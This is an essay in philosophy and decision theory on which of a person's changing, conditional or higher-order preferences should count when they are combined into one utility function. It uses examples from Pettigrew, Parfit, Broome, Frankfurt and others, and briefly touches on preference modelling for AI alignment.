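# Which of a person's preferences should count when they are combined into one utility function

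## The problem and the terms it needs

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, represents what a person wants with a utility function. The function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change* (2023) that decision theorists have mostly assumed that each person has one stable set of preferences. But people want different things at twenty and at sixty, in company and alone, and when the same question is worded differently. Anyone who combines these preferences into one utility function must decide which to include and how much weight to give each.

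*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) introduces the problem with a series of invented people. One of them, Aneri, has two job offers, one to train as a police officer and one to work as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job mostly involves following protocols that committees have written without her, but it leaves some room for self-direction, while police work leaves very little. If her values stay as they are, conservation will suit her and police work will frustrate her. But she knows that people tend to take on the values of their workplace, and that police training would probably make her value conformity more. Police work would then fit her new values very slightly better than conservation work fits her present ones.

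Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. If he signs up now, he can never opt out. He would like to sign up because he thinks giving to charity is important, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

Aneri's values change only if she makes one of the two choices, whereas Fernando's will change whatever he does. His decision determines only whether he will be free to act on his new values.

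### What a utility function requires

A preference is a person's ranking of one situation above another, held at some time and in some circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) similarly defines it as a subject's comparative evaluation. It also explains that situations make better objects of preference than goods do, because whether someone prefers wood to bricks depends on whether they mean to keep warm or to build a shelter. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone. Strohmaier and Messerli reject this, partly because a preference that merely redescribes behaviour cannot explain it. They treat preferences as mental states that cause choices in the right conditions. The problem of conflicting preferences is much easier to state in those terms.

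A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. People's preferences are often incomplete. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Sometimes reflection reveals a ranking the person already had. In other cases there are several ways to fill the gap, or none, and whoever builds the utility function will be making a decision that the person has not made.

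Transitivity means that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In the usual argument for it, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to trade a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, leaving her with the same stamp and thirty cents less. Philosophers dispute whether this proves her irrational, but no assignment of numbers can represent her preferences, because the number for A would have to be higher than itself.

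Completeness and transitivity at best put outcomes in order. Decisions under uncertainty need more, because they depend on how much better one outcome is than another. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an applicant who has a 40 per cent chance of getting into a university. Getting in has utility 20, being rejected −10, and not applying 0. The expected utility of applying is the average of the first two utilities weighted by their probabilities, 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so the applicant should apply. If being rejected had utility −15 instead, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the expected utility of applying would be −1 and the applicant should not apply.

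The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are therefore meaningful, though the numbers themselves are not. Pettigrew compares utility to temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same weather, and we convert one to the other by multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant. In his example, three outcomes have utilities 8, 2 and 1. Doubling each number and adding 1 gives 17, 5 and 3, which represent the same person equally well. The first outcome's utility is four times the second's on the old scale but 3.4 times on the new one, so that ratio depends on the scale and isn't a fact about the person. On both scales, however, the gap between the first and second outcomes is six times the gap between the second and third. Decision theorists measure such gaps with gambles. If someone is indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, then B's utility is halfway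 between those of A and C.

Suppose someone prefers A to B today and B to A tomorrow. If each day's ranking is complete and transitive, each day has its own utility function. No single function can represent both rankings, because it would have to give A both a higher and a lower number than B. Putting dates on the outcomes resolves some of these conflicts. Soup on Monday and soup on Friday are then different outcomes, and one function can rank them differently. Dates do not resolve Fernando's conflict, because his present and later preferences disagree about the same outcome, a tenth of his pension going to charity after he retires.

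Rankings that never conflict are easy to combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rule that puts X above Y if any of the rankings does. Once two rankings conflict, no equally simple rule is plausible in every case. Declaring a tie wherever they disagree would leave Fernando indifferent even if he now cared passionately about charity and would later only slightly favour his children. Counting votes treats all the rankings as equally important. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause proved in 1986 that no rule using only the order of the outcomes can meet four reasonable-looking conditions and also guarantee a complete and transitive result.

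That is a good reason to work with gaps as well as rankings, but each function has its own arbitrary unit. A gap of 6 for Fernando today and a gap of 6 for Fernando at seventy may not represent equally strong preferences. To add the gaps together, we first need a common scale.

A synthesis is the construction of one utility function from many preferences, which may conflict. A preference's weight is how much it counts in the synthesis. Selves can also have weights. A self is the person at one time, or in one possible life, with the preferences they hold there. Some philosophers use the word in a stronger sense, such as Derek Parfit, who argued that a person is a succession of overlapping selves, joined to varying degrees by memory and character. We can say that Fernando's present self and his retired self disagree without accepting Parfit's view.

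Pettigrew credits Sarah Moss with pressing the objection that there is nothing left to combine, because a person's present utilities already include however much consideration the person wants to give to past and future values. He replies that this would be right if utilities only summarized someone's overall preferences between actions. He takes them instead to be states of mind that come before those preferences, and on that view Aneri has one set of values now and may well have another in ten years. He calls the values she has at each time her local utilities and distinguishes them from the utilities she should decide with, which a synthesis is supposed to produce.

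Strohmaier and Messerli add the case of Luke, who values hard work and resents the fact that he will one day prefer to retire and go fishing. He might even save less so that he cannot afford to retire. Luke takes his later preferences into account, but as something to thwart. He cannot use his present preferences to decide whether he is entitled to do this without assuming that they have the authority to settle the matter.

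### Four kinds of conflict

Preferences that resist combination can come apart in at least four ways.

- Between times: someone on the political left at twenty is on the right at sixty, with no particular event to explain the shift.
- Between circumstances: at one o'clock a person wants five minutes on social media, and once logged on wants thirty.
- Between ways of asking: a patient accepts an operation that nine in ten survive and refuses the same operation when the surgeon mentions that one in ten die.
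- Between possible lives: a philosopher who could teach in Oxford or play the folk fiddle in Sweden would, whichever life they took up, come to prefer that one.

The first two examples follow Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), and the fiddler comes from Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007). One case can belong under several of these headings. Aneri's preferences conflict between times, since she may want different things later, and also between possible lives, since she will come to love conformity only if she joins the police.

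These kinds of conflict still need to be separated, because they differ in which of the opposed preferences the person comes to have, and when. In a conflict between times, both opposed selves exist, one after the other, if the person lives long enough, whereas the professor and the fiddler never both exist. Bykvist isolates this feature by supposing that a person's attitudes stay constant throughout each possible life and so differ only between lives. In the social media case, the preferences alternate. The person wants five minutes again as soon as they log off, and the same reversal may happen the next day.

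When a person's answers conflict depending on how the question is asked, there may be no underlying preference to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a group of psychologists, including John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who hold that people construct their overall preferences when someone elicits them, under the influence of the framing. If they are right about the patient, neither answer reports an attitude the patient already had, and averaging the answers would mean averaging two effects of the surgeon's wording.

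Some changes of preference involve no conflict in any of these senses. Suppose a person is indifferent between two lottery tickets and then learns that the one on the left has won. They now want the left ticket, but they wanted a winning ticket all along. Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference like the one for the left ticket derived, because it follows from a more basic preference and a belief. A fundamental preference does not rest on another preference. When a derived preference changes because the person has learned something true, nobody needs to weigh the old one against the new. It can be hard to tell which kind has changed. A new father who no longer cares about travelling may have discovered something about what he always wanted, or he may simply want something else.

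### Three questions

Pettigrew's book is about what a person should choose. Which life would be better for that person and what someone acting on their behalf should aim for are separate questions. The three are easy to confuse because the same cases can illustrate all of them.

In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) asks what it is prudent to do when our actions will shape our preferences. Bykvist (2007) asks which of the resulting lives is better for the person who leads it. The answers can differ, as Fernando's case shows. He may have excellent reasons to sign his money over to strangers, yet be no better off for getting what he wants. People have preferences about justice, tradition and the welfare of others as well as their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that one cannot tie preference closely to both choice and welfare.

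The psychologist Daniel Kahneman draws a related distinction between decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a choice, and experienced utility, how the outcome feels when it happens. A utility function that represents one may represent the other poorly.

People change, which also makes it hard to say what is good for them. In *Prudence* (1980), Bricker treats calling a life prudent as an objective claim about how it measures up to the person's own concept of the good. But that concept may change radically over a lifetime. Voorhoeve contends that one argument for equating welfare with the satisfaction of preferences fails, because people care which preferences they have and can change them. If Voorhoeve is right, we might not know which job would be better for Aneri even from a flawless synthesis of her preferences.

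Acting for another person raises considerations that the other two questions do not. Even if a careers adviser knew that police work would be better for Aneri, the adviser might still be wrong to steer her into it. If Fernando signs, retires, and asks for his money back, what the trustee should do may depend much more on what Fernando agreed to and who has the authority to release him than on which of his two preferences is wiser. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that outsiders who decide which of a person's preferences belong to the "core" of that person's welfare find it hard to avoid paternalism. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate, Pettigrew distinguishes the problem for an individual facing a major decision from the problem of when a government may legitimately intervene in people's lives.

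So we might need more than one utility function for the same person. A function meant to guide Fernando's own choice should include his concern for strangers, but one meant to measure how well his life goes arguably has to exclude it. A trustee might have to leave out any preferences that Fernando has not authorised the trustee to pursue.

The question of choice has five main candidate answers. The first is that a person should go by the preferences they have when they decide. The second is that they should go by the preferences they will have when the effects of the decision arrive. The third is that they should go by their most enduring preferences, those they hold for the longest part of their life. The fourth is that they should go by their best informed preferences, those they would have after calm deliberation with all the relevant facts and no errors of reasoning. The fifth is that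 they should use a weighted mixture of their past, present and future preferences.

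## Preferences that depend on circumstances

Some preferences seem to conflict only because we have stated them too briefly. Someone who picks an apple on Wednesday and an orange on Saturday seems to have reversed a preference, but may have wanted apples on weekdays and oranges at weekends all along. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, discusses cases like this in a post, *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* (2019). In another of his examples, a person prefers oranges if, and only if, they have been eating apples all week and have become bored with them. A conditional preference is a preference for something if some condition holds. Armstrong had already used the term for preferences that depend on facts about the world, such as wanting to believe a claim if there are strong arguments for it. In the boredom example, the condition is the person's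 own recent experience.

Suppose a man will eat either an apple or an orange on each of two days. He prefers apples, but doesn't want one two days in a row. If we ask him on the first day which fruit he prefers, he will say apples. A utility function built from that answer alone might give every apple a value of, say, 1 and every orange 0. Two apples would then have the highest total, although the second would bore him.

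We could instead assign utilities to histories, meaning whole sequences of events. For example, the function could give 1 for eating an apple on the first day, and 1 for eating whichever fruit he did not eat that day on the second.

| First day, second day | Score from the first day's answer | Score over histories |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, apple | 2 | 1 |
| Apple, orange | 1 | 2 |
| Orange, apple | 1 | 1 |
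| Orange, orange | 0 | 0 |

An apple followed by an orange now ranks highest. The man can rank the four histories the same way on both days, so he has not changed his mind. His two seemingly opposed preferences about fruit are one preference about sequences of fruit.

Putting dates on the outcomes would not have been enough here, because boredom makes the value of the second fruit depend on the first. If he just liked apples on weekdays and oranges at weekends, we could score each day separately and add the results. But he prefers apple-orange to apple-apple, and orange-apple to orange-orange. The first preference requires an orange on the second day to score more than an apple, and the second requires the orange to score less, so no fixed pair of scores for that day can produce both.

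The same difficulty comes up when programming machines to make a series of decisions. Programmers commonly use a reward function that gives a number to each step from one state of the world to the next. But people also have preferences about how events unfold, as Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*. One person wants dessert after the main course and another wants it first. A function that scores each step separately cannot express either preference unless the description of each state includes what the diner has already eaten. Klassen and colleagues note that one can instead define the reward on the entire sequence of states and actions, and their example gives a reward of 1 only if the person eats dessert after the main course. This takes very little memory, as does the fruit example, which requires keeping track of only the first day's fruit.

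Armstrong also considers a person who wants apples today, would want oranges tomorrow, and wrongly believes today that he will want apples tomorrow. If he has to order both days' fruit in advance, he will order two apples. The function over histories gives that order a score of 1, while an apple followed by an orange would score 2. This seems right, since he will be eating the fruit he likes less on the second day. But we could not have got this function by asking him on the first day, because he would sincerely have told us that he wanted two apples.

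Armstrong describes this as a known problem with one-step hypotheticals, his term for short questions that draw out a judgement without leading the person far from their present state of mind. He considers it a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time. He adds that, in theory, assessing them at a single moment could be enough if the person also has a general wish to follow different tastes at different times. Without such a wish, the man still has a conditional preference for oranges, but nobody will discover it until he has eaten the first apple.

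### One lasting value with changing sources

Pettigrew calls the general form of this approach the Unchanging Utility Solution. On this view, a person's values may seem to change over time, but only the things that supply what the person values actually change.

In Pettigrew's main example, a friend offers on Monday to deliver a tub of either lemon sorbet or dark chocolate ice cream on Friday. Pettigrew imagines that he enjoys the sorbet more at the start of the week and the chocolate more on Fridays, so he should obviously ask for chocolate. He values the pleasure of eating equally all week, and only the flavour that gives him more of it changes. He compares this to a change in exchange rates. If £10 buys more than $10 on Monday and less on Friday, someone who prefers pounds on Monday and dollars on Friday has valued purchasing power throughout.

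Another of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, can buy a bargain ticket now for a theme park full of frightening rides, but he would not use it until he is old. He would love the rides today, but he would not enjoy them in old age. He wants physical pleasure from a theme park, so he should not buy the ticket. Pettigrew also recalls telling his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then eat it, and he hated it. The joke works because his brother was using his present dislike to judge meals that he would enjoy by then.

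George Stigler and Gary Becker went much further in 1977. They tried to explain addiction and the effects of advertising without assuming that anyone's tastes change, though other economists usually attribute both to changes in what people value. Becker later developed the approach into a book.

On this view, we score a history by measuring how much the person gets, at each moment, of the thing they always value. We then combine these amounts, for instance by adding them up. Eating sorbet on Monday and chocolate on Friday scores higher than eating them in the reverse order, although the person eats the same two tubs either way.

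The lasting value is easy to identify in the ice cream case but harder in Aneri's, because her values may shift with her job. Pettigrew thinks the most natural answer is that she always values getting what she prefers or endorses. We can then do the calculation even though what she prefers still changes. We score each moment of each career by how well it satisfies the preferences she has at that moment, and we add up the scores. All her preferences count, but each only for the part of her life when she holds it.

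Pettigrew accepts this treatment of ice cream and theme parks, but he has two objections to using it for every change of values. The first concerns Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she is writing, she will care intensely about having written a book and very little about the process of writing it. She also knows that authors stop caring so much once they have finished. So she will never be getting what she most wants at the time, and the Unchanging Utility Solution implies that she should not start. Pettigrew finds this implausible, because it is not irrational to work for years towards something one values, even if one will value it much less once it is finished or will not live to see it.

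Pettigrew also objects that the Unchanging Utility Solution makes it too easy to justify changing one's values. On this view, Aneri has to join the police because police work would end up suiting her very slightly better, however much her values would change. If a third job would make her want only to follow orders, and would then satisfy that wish completely, she ought to take it. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if one were happy to give it up for any values that were easier to satisfy. He agrees that people should be free to escape their current values, since they might otherwise never outgrow them, but he objects that the calculation gives no weight to the values Aneri has when she decides.

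He mentions that one way to rescue Chinara is to let each of her selves score the whole history rather than only its own moment. The years in which she longed to have written a book would then count in favour of writing it. But this means averaging over her values and giving up the claim that they never change.

### How finely to describe what a person chooses

We removed the conflict in the fruit example by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that "an orange" became "an orange after an apple". But if we can add any detail we like, this method will remove every conflict, including the real ones.

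*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) explains the difficulty with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains to stay at home, though cultured to turn them down for Rome. His preferences form a circle, which violates transitivity, but he doesn't seem irrational.

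The usual remedy is to split staying at home into two outcomes, one in which Maurice is a coward and one in which he isn't. His ranking, from best to worst, is then home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice. His preferences no longer go in a circle, so a utility function can represent them.

Broome noticed that this remedy works for anybody. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", which makes their preferences transitive. If we always allowed this, requiring transitivity would rule out no preferences. Even the stamp collector could claim that a stamp is a different thing when the alternative is B than when it is C.

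Filipović shows how serious this problem is with an invented investor called Herb, whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he happens to hate the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, and of buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault. These preferences form a cycle, but they become consistent if we split Fiat into two options, as we did with Maurice's evening at home.

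Broome answers that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. If it really is cowardly for Maurice to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, this makes staying at home worse, and he may treat it as a different outcome from staying at home when mountaineering was not an option. Broome also states the rule as allowing people to describe outcomes as finely as they like, provided that they are indifferent between any two that no justifier separates.

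Broome's rule conflicts with a view common among decision theorists. Following David Hume, they hold that no preference is irrational by itself, and that rationality requires only that preferences be consistent with one another. Broome's rule requires somebody to decide which differences are worth caring about, and the person who holds the preferences may disagree.

Filipović doubts that anyone can draw the line. He changes the story so that Maurice would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains and feeling silly for having turned down real ones. We could say whether feeling silly makes the evening worse in the way that cowardice does if we already knew whether Maurice was entitled to treat the two evenings as different outcomes, but that is what we needed the rule to determine. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred does not. If it doesn't count,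 Maurice may wonder why he should obey a rule that leaves out something he minds about.

Other philosophers have tried to stay closer to Hume. In 1996, James Dreier proposed testing the new descriptions with imaginary comparisons. Maurice can never actually choose between mountaineering and staying at home without cowardice, since staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative. But he can imagine the choice, and his preferences are transitive if and only if he would rather stay at home. Filipović replies that Herb can also supply suitable imaginary preferences, so he would pass the test.

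In 2020 Mamou argued that the problem does not arise, because decision theory applies only once the description contains every detail that matters to the person, which leaves nothing to split. But it matters a great deal to Herb whether the alternative to Fiat is Volkswagen, so he would include that in the description from the start.

Filipović concludes that limits on splitting outcomes will always be too permissive if they are based on the person's own concerns, and that limits from outside need a separate theory to justify them. He would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that preferences must be transitive in some areas of life but not in others. This might be a good account of rationality, but it is little use to anyone who needs one utility function for all of a person's choices, because no utility function can represent cyclic preferences.

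Anyone attempting a synthesis will therefore have to make some judgements of the kind Broome describes, but many of them are easy. For example, boredom changes what it is like to eat the next apple, and almost everyone would agree that this is a reason to want something else. Boredom also explains choices other than the original one, since the same person will presumably tire of pears too, whereas Herb's conditions only restate his choices.

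We can't rely on this contrast entirely. In another version of the story, Herb thinks Italian car shares will do worse when set against German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. He now has a reason of sorts, though a terrible one. But his mistake here is about share prices, so evidence could correct it.

Broome's rule also shows why adding conditions to preferences cannot remove every conflict between ways of asking. The patient who refuses an operation only when the surgeon mentions the deaths would no longer contradict himself if we wrote "if the surgeon has mentioned deaths" into his refusal. But the operation and its risks are the same whether or not the surgeon mentions them. Hearing the word "die" might cause enough dread to make the days before surgery worse, and this could be a justifier. Otherwise, the condition hides a conflict that the patient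 would probably want to know about.

### Conditions nobody has noticed

Armstrong's fruit example appears to have started as an objection to his earlier post, *One-step hypothetical preferences*. The post assumed that a person who judges one situation better than another does not also judge it worse. Gordon Worley commented that someone who prefers an apple today and an orange tomorrow seems to violate this assumption. He recognized that he might have missed a condition, such as the time, and that including it would remove the contradiction. But he worried that if it was so easy to miss a condition in a choice between apples and oranges, people might be missing far more important ones elsewhere, and an AI system built on their account of human preferences might leave them out too.

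Armstrong replied that he regarded the reversal as another example of conditional preferences. Worley agreed that it helps to make preferences depend on the environment, and if necessary on the whole history of the observable universe. But the idea had not been obvious, and Armstrong had needed to write a post about it. Worley therefore did not count its success with fruit as evidence for or against the model being good enough for building AI systems that do what people want. Armstrong called this a valid point.

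His one-line answer handles the example, but Worley worries about examples that nobody has thought of. Missing a condition can damage a synthesis. Suppose we overlook the man's boredom and record that he prefers apples on the first day and oranges on the second. If we treat this as a conflict and average the two, an apple and an orange each get 0.5 on either day. All four histories then score 1, and we have lost the variety that was all he cared about. Someone who adds conditions too freely makes the opposite mistake and finds no conflict in people who are badly torn.

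### Wanting something only if one still wants it

Some preferences are persistence-conditional, meaning that the person wants something later only if they still want it then. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines wanting now to swim when the moon rises. He may want this only if he still wants to swim at moonrise. If he has lost interest by then, his earlier wish gives him no reason to swim, and it need not be weighed against his present wish to stay dry.

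Parfit thinks many desires are like this when we have them because we expect to be satisfied if we get the thing, or distressed if we miss it. Once the desire has gone, we will feel neither. Erik's interest in the theme park is an example.

But many other desires do not depend on the person continuing to have them. Parfit describes meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions and her fears of failing. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. He knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will soon fade, but he wants her to succeed even after he has forgotten her. The clearest cases are desires about what happens after one's death, such as Parfit's desire that Venice never be destroyed. He also describes someone who, between the ages of seven and twenty-four, wanted above all to be a poet. This person knew that other careers might tempt him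 and wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else.

We can find out which kind of desire someone has by asking whether they want the thing even if they later stop wanting it. Parfit asks himself this in a version of the Venice case where he spends fifty years working to save the city, and he answers yes.

Bykvist uses the distinction to argue that knowing more would not always make a person's preferences the same across possible lives. A bachelor who favours marriage might learn that he would not favour it once he was married. If he wants to be married only on condition that he would go on favouring it, he will then see no point in marrying, and Bykvist guesses that many people now think of marriage in this way. But another bachelor may believe that marriage is sacred and that its value does not depend on whether husbands and wives are glad of it. Learning that he would lose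 his enthusiasm gives him no reason to give up the ideal.

Bykvist argues that ideals in general are not conditional on the person continuing to hold them. His wish to be honest and healthy in the future also covers a future in which he has become dishonest and lazy and no longer cares. If the wish made an exception for that future, it would hardly be a commitment to honesty.

This helps explain where the Unchanging Utility Solution goes wrong. Its scoring counts an event only if the person wants it when it happens, so it treats every preference as persistence-conditional. That works for a desire for ice cream, but Chinara's desire to have written a book may not be persistence-conditional. She may want the book to exist whether or not she still cares about it by then.

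Even when a preference really is persistence-conditional, it does not give us a complete utility function. By the swimmer's preference, if he still wants to swim at moonrise, swimming is better than not swimming. If he no longer wants to, the preference gives him no reason to choose either. But a utility function must also compare a night when he wants to swim and does with a night when he has lost the wish and stays at home. His conditional preference doesn't determine whether the second night is worse than the first.

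We could say that satisfied desires are always worth having, which would make the night with the swim better. The Unchanging Utility Solution relies on this assumption, so it favours any change of values that leaves a person more satisfied. Bykvist's example makes the assumption look odd. If every satisfied desire made a life better, and desiring something meant only preferring it to its absence, people could improve their lives by acquiring a desire not to have headaches and then not having headaches. Bykvist is neutral about not having a headache, though he is against having one.

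Fernando's case is harder than the swimmer's because he wants his pension to go to charity even if he later changes his mind. That is why a scheme he can never leave appeals to him. If his preference depended on his still wanting this when he retired, he would have no conflict to resolve. He could wait and see, and he would have no use for the scheme.

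## Preferences about one's own preferences

Fernando wants part of his pension to go to charity even if he changes his mind. If he also hopes not to become someone who cares less about strangers, he has a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or how to combine them. Meta-preferences might settle some of the conflicts that we cannot remove by adding conditions. If a person wants two incompatible things but would rather want only one of them, perhaps we should count only that one.

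Excluding preferences that a person would prefer not to have is attractive because it would judge them by that person's own standards. Followers of Hume doubt that anyone can criticise another person's basic preferences, but a preference can fail by the standards of the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of an addict who would prefer not to prefer smoking and a malevolent person who would prefer not to prefer evil actions.

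### Where the idea comes from

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) uses meta-preferences to explain what makes someone a person and what free will is. He calls a desire to do or not to do something a first-order desire. Many animals have these, but he thinks only humans also have second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have certain desires.

Frankfurt's best-known example is an unwilling addict, who wants to take a drug and also wants not to. He hates his addiction and wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this kind of wish a second-order volition. When the addict takes the drug anyway, he can truthfully say he did so against his will. Frankfurt contrasts him with an addict he calls a wanton, who may feel the same two desires but does not care which one he acts on.

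The philosopher Greenspan points out, against a common misreading of this view, that a smoker may want not to be moved by her craving without wanting to be rid of it. Someone on a diet, for example, might be glad to have a good appetite and want only to keep it from determining what she eats. When we combine preferences into one utility function, we can give the dieter what she wants by giving her appetite little weight. But a smoker who wants to lose her craving wants to change herself, and no choice of weights will do that.

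In 1974 Richard Jeffrey brought preferences about preferences into decision theory. In his theory, people rank propositions, including propositions about what they themselves prefer. This lets us describe a reluctant smoker without contradiction. She prefers smoking to abstaining, but she would prefer to have the opposite preference.

In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen criticized economists for using a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. Someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", he wrote (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). John Harsanyi had already given each person two orderings, one ethical and one subjective. But as *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) explains, Sen objected that this left no basis for choosing when the two conflicted. He proposed that people also rank possible orderings.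 Someone could then judge an unselfish ordering morally best to act on, and a purely selfish one worst, without claiming to act on the best one.

Sen's higher ranking expresses moral judgements, while Frankfurt's addict wants a certain desire to prevail. The two can differ, since people sometimes admire a saint's preferences without wishing to acquire them. If we let a higher ranking settle a person's conflicts, we therefore need to know whether it expresses their moral judgements or the preferences they want to act on. Otherwise we might settle the conflicts by moral judgements alone, even for someone who wants morality to have only some influence on their life.

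### Letting meta-preferences decide

Pettigrew uses the name "Utility of Utility Solution" for the proposal that people should defer to their higher-order preferences when their values might change. A person's first-order utilities measure how much they value outcomes, leaving aside what they themselves will value. Their second-order utilities measure how much they value having a given set of first-order utilities.

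He notes that Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to this in 2006. An Oxford University Press blog post (2021) explains the difficulty she saw. Some big decisions crucially and irreversibly change the beliefs and desires we use to make decisions. If we weigh the costs and benefits beforehand, we have to use our current mindset, which the choice is about to change. Second-order preferences would help if they stayed the same while first-order ones changed, because we could then use them to judge the change.

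In Pettigrew's main example, a man is deciding whether to adopt a child. He currently prefers to remain child-free, but he would like to be someone who prefers being a parent. He knows that he will come to prefer parenthood if he adopts, and that he will still prefer being child-free if he doesn't. According to the Utility of Utility Solution, he should adopt.

Two methods lead to this answer. He could maximise his second-order utility by choosing whatever will give him the first-order utilities he most wants to have. Or he could average the first-order utilities he might have, weighting each set by how much he wants to have it. Suppose he gives a second-order utility of 6 to having a parent's values and 4 to keeping his present ones, and that both sets are already on a common scale.

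| | Adopting | Remaining child-free |
|---|---|---|
| His present values (weight 4) | 2 | 10 |
| A parent's values (weight 6) | 9 | 3 |
| Weighted total | 62 | 58 |

Both methods favour adoption here. But if he would be a less enthusiastic parent, whose values gave 7 to adopting and 4 to remaining child-free, the weighted totals would be 50 for adopting and 64 for remaining child-free. He should then remain child-free if he uses the weighted method, but adopt if he maximises second-order utility.

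Maximising second-order utility takes no account of whether a person ever satisfies the preferences he acquires. Oddly, if a man who wished he wanted a child came to long for one but never had one, he would score as highly as a contented father, because he would have exactly the values he wished for. Pettigrew suggests that the weighted method may be better.

The weighted method has a problem, however, because utility scales have no fixed zero. Suppose we add 10 to the man's second-order utilities, so that the weights become 16 and 14. With the numbers in the table, adopting now scores 172 and remaining child-free scores 188, so the recommendation has reversed even though his preferences haven't changed. We therefore can't simply use second-order utilities as weights. We would have to ask him how much weight each set of values should get, which is a different question from how much he would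 like to have those values.

### When both levels change together

Pettigrew first objects that second-order preferences can change too. Suppose a woman prefers not to have children and is glad to have that preference. If she adopts a child, she will come to prefer being a parent and will be glad of that instead. Her current second-order preferences favour not adopting, but her later ones would favour adopting, so she has to decide which to use. To decide in the same way, she would need third-order preferences about which second-order preferences to have. Those might change as well, and the regress could continue forever.

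In practice, a person would soon run out of higher-order preferences to consult. Pettigrew imagines wishing that he valued Handel above *The X Factor* while hating himself for the snobbery of this wish. This example involves a third-order preference, and he thinks anything higher is a little far-fetched.

Second-order preferences also cause trouble if they always oppose a person's first-order ones, because the person then approves of whichever values they don't hold. A man who prefers to be child-free might wish he wanted children, but if he became a parent and was happy to be one, he might wish he preferred the child-free life.

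Frankfurt's work suggests a reply, because he faced a similar regress. Critics asked why, if second-order desires have authority over first-order ones, third-order desires don't have authority over second-order ones. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one of their first-order desires, which leaves no further question to settle at a higher level. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this was arbitrary, because calling the commitment decisive was just refusing to consider desires of a higher order (quoted in Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*).

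Frankfurt later admitted that his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". He tried to improve it with the example of someone rechecking a sum, which *Frankfurt II*, a set of MIT lecture notes, discusses. We could check a sum forever, but it is not arbitrary to stop once we are confident that another check would give the same result. Similarly, someone who has thought about a desire and has no doubts left about it has a good reason to stop thinking. Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's attempts solve the regress but denies that they explain what makes someone a person.

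This may be a good answer to Watson, but it does not answer Pettigrew. Watson's regress arises for a person at a single time, whereas Pettigrew's arises between the same person at different times. The woman who is glad to be child-free can reflect until she has no doubts, and so can the mother she might become. Both would then have good reasons to stop reflecting, but they would still disagree. If two people carefully check the same sum and get different answers, at least one of them has made a mistake, but the woman and the mother could disagree without either having made one.

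The proposal is therefore incomplete. It works best for people whose second-order preferences will survive the change. For example, a smoker may have wanted for twenty years to be rid of his craving and know that he would be glad to have lost it. His second-order preferences favour the same result before and after he gives up smoking.

### Why the higher level should win

Pettigrew doubts that we should always defer to second-order preferences, even when they are stable. He regards a person's utilities as incoherent if the second-order ones favour first-order ones that the person does not have. But there is usually more than one way to make incoherent attitudes coherent. Suppose someone believes that the temperature is below 15°C and disbelieves that it is below 30°C. They could give up the belief, the disbelief, or both.

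A man who enjoys spy fiction but would rather enjoy Virginia Woolf could try to develop a taste for Woolf, stop wishing for a different taste, or change both attitudes a little. The Utility of Utility Solution always gives this wish priority over his current taste, and Pettigrew can find no principled reason for this.

The best candidate for a reason to favour second-order preferences is that they express a person's reflective judgement, whereas first-order desires may just happen to them. This seems right for the unwilling addict, who regards his craving as a force other than his own. David Lewis went further and held that valuing something is desiring to desire it, a view *Frankfurt II* also discusses. If Lewis is right, a man who enjoys spy fiction but wants to enjoy Woolf already values her novels, and his taste for spy fiction is only a desire.

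Pettigrew agrees that reflection can improve a person's preferences if they are irrational. For instance, someone might notice that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and correct this. But he asks whether improvement in preferences that are already rational should be judged by the old values or the new ones.

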